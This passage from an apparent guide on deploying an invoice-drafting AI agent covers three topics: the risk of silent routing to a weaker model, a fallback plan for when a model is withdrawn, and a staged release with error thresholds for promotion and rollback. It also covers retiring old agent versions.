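An agent may use more than one model even when nobody has updated anything. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the June 2026 launch, describes safeguards that sent some Fable 5 requests to a weaker model. An approver who tested an agent built on Fable 5 might have had little evidence about how the agent behaved on those requests.

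Suppose a safeguard of this kind diverted 2% of the company's invoices, perhaps because they listed laboratory chemicals. The main model gets 0.5% of its drafts wrong, and the weaker one gets 10% wrong:

0.98 × 0.5% + 0.02 × 10% = 0.69%

The total is within the 1% limit, so the agent could easily pass gate 6 while getting one diverted invoice in ten wrong. Only about 13 of the 628 test invoices would reach the weaker model, and it would have roughly a one in four chance of handling all 13 correctly. The company should log which model answered each request and test the weaker model on a full set of invoices. If the supplier doesn't reveal which model answered, the company could send the kinds of invoice most likely to be diverted straight to a clerk.

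A model can also become unavailable at short notice. The US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models from 12 June 2026 until 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). At 24 invoices per working day, the manufacturing company would have received about 310 during those 13 working days. A team under that pressure might simply have entered another model's name in the settings.

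The company should therefore approve a fallback model in advance, with its own results for gates 6 and 7. The invariants carry over only if the surrounding system does not change. A model from another supplier may format its tool calls differently, and any code that translates them needs testing too. Anthropic's two most advanced models became unavailable at the same time, so neither could have replaced the other. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the agents they studied relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so a company that keeps a second vendor's agent in reserve should check whether both agents use the same supplier's models. Paying invoices by hand is also an acceptable fallback if enough clerks still know how.

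### Staged release

Even thorough gates can miss problems that appear only in live work, so it is safer to extend an agent's authority gradually. The World Economic Forum recommends starting with conservative settings and granting more authority only when both test evidence and live monitoring support it. The company could release its invoice agent like this.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Condition for promotion | Condition for moving back |
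|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Prepare drafts that nobody can pay, while clerks work as usual | At most two wrong drafts in 628 current invoices | None, because no draft takes effect |
| Limited | Draft payments for a fifth of invoices, about 100 a month | An audit of two months' payments finds at most one wrong, and a live shutdown drill succeeds | Clerks find three wrong drafts in a month |
| Full | Draft payments for all suppliers | The finance system can lock approved drafts, and all eight gates pass with editing restored | Clerks find seven wrong drafts in a month |
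| Extended | Edit its own drafts as well | No further stage | Clerks find seven wrong drafts in a month, or a lock fails |

The limit of seven comes from the error rate the company accepted. With 500 drafts a month and a 1% error rate, clerks who catch 60% of errors would find three wrong drafts in an average month, and would find seven or more by chance in only about 3% of months. If the error rate rose to 3%, they would have about an 80% chance of finding at least seven in the first month. A lower limit would catch a decline sooner but would interrupt a sound agent more often.

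If the agent violates an invariant at any stage, it stops without waiting for a monthly count. Any clerk should be able to move the agent back a stage, but only the finance controller should be able to promote it. The company should decide in advance what happens to drafts already in the queue after a rollback, since a clerk may have to check each one.

A new model can go through the shadow stage beside the old one. Both receive the same invoices, and a clerk checks those where their drafts differ. If there are 20 of these out of 500, this takes much less time than checking all 500. The clerk should also check a random sample of the drafts that agree, because both models may misread the same smudged total.

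When the new version takes over, the company has to retire the old one. The Forum asks organisations to remove a retired agent's credentials, close its automated routes and give its unfinished work to a person or a successor. Otherwise the old version could still draft payments after everyone has stopped checking its work. If the company wants to keep the old version for a rollback, it can disable the credential and rerun the gates before using that version again.
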